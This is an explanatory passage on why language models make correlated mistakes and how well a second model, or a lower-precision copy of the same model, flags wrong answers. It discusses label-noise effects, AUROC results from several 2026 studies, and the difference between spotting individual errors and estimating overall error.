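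Tieman and Markou found that some pairs of language models share more wrong answers than other pairs of similar ability. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their responses to unrelated prompts, both separately and together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, but the average partial correlation was only −0.22.

Language models may also share errors because they prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. The largest shared pattern beyond overall skill followed the letters rather than the questions, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

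Flawed answer keys can make models' errors seem to grow more alike as the models improve. Suppose 5% of the labels for pairs of responses are wrong, and two judges are truly 96.7% accurate and make independent mistakes. Both judges usually choose the better response in the mislabelled pairs, so both are marked wrong. Their measured accuracy is 92% and their error correlation is 0.56, the same as for the three judges from different companies. For judges with a measured accuracy of 66%, the same flawed labels would produce a correlation of only 0.03.

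Hossain and colleagues checked for this by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, which hardly changed the correlation. But they report this check for their main group of open-weight judges, where we would expect little change. They also adjusted the results of the six commercial judges for difficulty, which left the RewardBench correlation at 0.47. They estimated difficulty from the open-weight judges, whose mistakes correlate at only 0.07 with those of the commercial judges, so the adjustment could have little effect.

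Label errors could explain the correlation of 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. That seems unlikely, although the judges may share a standard that differs from the annotators'. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme items was limited. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

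*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This correlation reflects knowledge that the models share as well as mistakes, because even a correct probability differs from the outcome of an uncertain event. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points.

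### What shared errors imply about low diversity

If more accurate language models do make more similar mistakes, low diversity between models goes with better performance, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it signalled poor generalisation. Someone who treated a high kappa between two models as a warning sign would tend to reject the best ones. Treating a high kappa as a sign of quality would be no safer, since two copies of a bad model also agree on everything.

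The trend is not a direct test of Huang and colleagues' metric, which gives each model its own kappa. It also concerns benchmark accuracy, not the generalisation gap.

Shared errors do make a second opinion less useful. This invented example compares two pairs of models.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Questions both get wrong | 6% | 20% |
| Matching answers when both are wrong | 75% | 45% |
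| Correlation between mistakes | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 5% | 18% |
| Share of one model's mistakes that the other repeats | 45% | 22.5% |
| Disagreement rate | 9.5% | 51% |

An answer is more likely to be right when the strong models agree on it than when the weak models do. But comparing the strong models' answers misses 45% of each model's mistakes, twice the share for the weak pair.

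### A second model as an error detector

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to flag answers that are probably wrong. The first model, the generator, answers a question. The second, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, and its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) provide two scores:

- Cross-model perplexity is high when the verifier gives the generator's tokens low probabilities. It is 1 divided by their geometric mean, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10.
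- Cross-model entropy is high when the verifier spreads its probability over many possible tokens, whichever one the generator chose.

Both scores take little compute because the verifier does not have to generate any text. The experiments used seven models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion weights.

The main measure of success is AUROC, another name for the AUC used with the chest X-rays. Here it is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. If three right answers score 1, 2 and 6 and two wrong ones score 5 and 9, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to score higher.

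The table shows the average AUROC for pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five percentage points above the generator's. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions with or without a supporting text, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
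| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the verifier whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the answer with the verifier's own | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Spread of meanings in ten answers by the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing the two models' answers did better than either new score on every benchmark, especially on GSM8K, but it requires the verifier to produce its own answer. Gorbett and Jana also tested the generator's own entropy, which needs no second model. Its AUROC on MMLU, averaged over all pairs, was 0.60, compared with 0.73 for cross-model perplexity. On TriviaQA without text, the generator's entropy scored higher, at 0.78 against 0.75.

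The method is weakest when the verifier shares the generator's mistake, because it then assigns the wrong answer a high probability. When OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions and Llama-3-8B checked them, Llama's average perplexity was about nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the other cases, including those where both were wrong.

On TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42 when Qwen-7B checked answers from Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge. That may not be the whole explanation, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which doesn't involve Qwen, had an even lower AUROC, 0.30. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

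A verifier about as accurate as the model it checks can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no relation to AUROC, and one of the best results, 0.90, came from two models of the same size, OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B. On TriviaQA, however, a larger gap helped.

### Copies at lower numerical precision

Someone who runs a small model on their own computer may not have a second model but can easily make a quantised copy. Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each is stored in fewer bits, which changes some of the model's answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested whether these changes reveal mistakes. An 8-bit copy answered multiple-choice questions, and a copy with fewer bits was given the same questions. The disagreement score was 1 minus the probability that the lower-bit copy assigned to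 the 8-bit copy's answer.

The experiment used two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The disagreement score that performed best on half of 8,398 questions was then tested on the other half. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | Extra work | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer probabilities | none | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | one 6-bit pass | 0.684 | 0.766 |
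| Disagreement after moving the answer options | one 8-bit pass | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between the copies was about as informative as the 8-bit copy's entropy, which can be computed without running a second copy. For the smaller model, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83, so the second copy mostly added information already available from the first. Adding disagreement to the confidence scores raised AUROC by 0.009 for the smaller model. For the larger model, the gain over entropy was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero on the test questions.

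Rounding itself doesn't seem to matter. Khan and T added random noise of the same average size as 4-bit rounding to the smaller model's weights, and the resulting disagreement was about as informative as with rounding. Moving each answer option to the next letter worked better, perhaps because it reveals answers that depend on the letter.

### One answer or the overall error

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure the share of answers that are wrong. A disagreement rate can equal the overall error without identifying which answers are wrong. The quantised copies of the smaller Qwen3 model illustrate both points. The 8-bit copy was wrong on 50.5% of all questions.

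| Second copy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 15.8% | 0.688 |
| 4-bit | 50.6% | 0.550 |
| 3-bit | 74.3% | 0.472 |

The 6-bit copy was the best at detecting individual mistakes, but its disagreement rate was less than a third of the true error because the two copies made mostly the same mistakes. The 4-bit copy's disagreement rate almost exactly matched the true error, but only by coincidence, since rounding had damaged the copy enough to change half its answers. Its disagreement was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

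The generalisation disagreement equality does not apply to these copies, because they come from a single training run.

The strong pair in the invented example has a disagreement rate of 9.5%, which is a good estimate of each model's 10% error rate. But if a developer rechecked only the answers on which the two models disagree, they would find 55% of the first model's mistakes, and the first model would be right on 42% of the answers they rechecked.

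With some labelled questions, a developer can turn a score for individual answers into an estimate of the overall error. Khan and T used half of their questions to convert entropy into a probability that the answer is right. For the smaller model, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 18 percentage points to three. A developer can then estimate the model's accuracy on new questions by averaging these probabilities, if the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.
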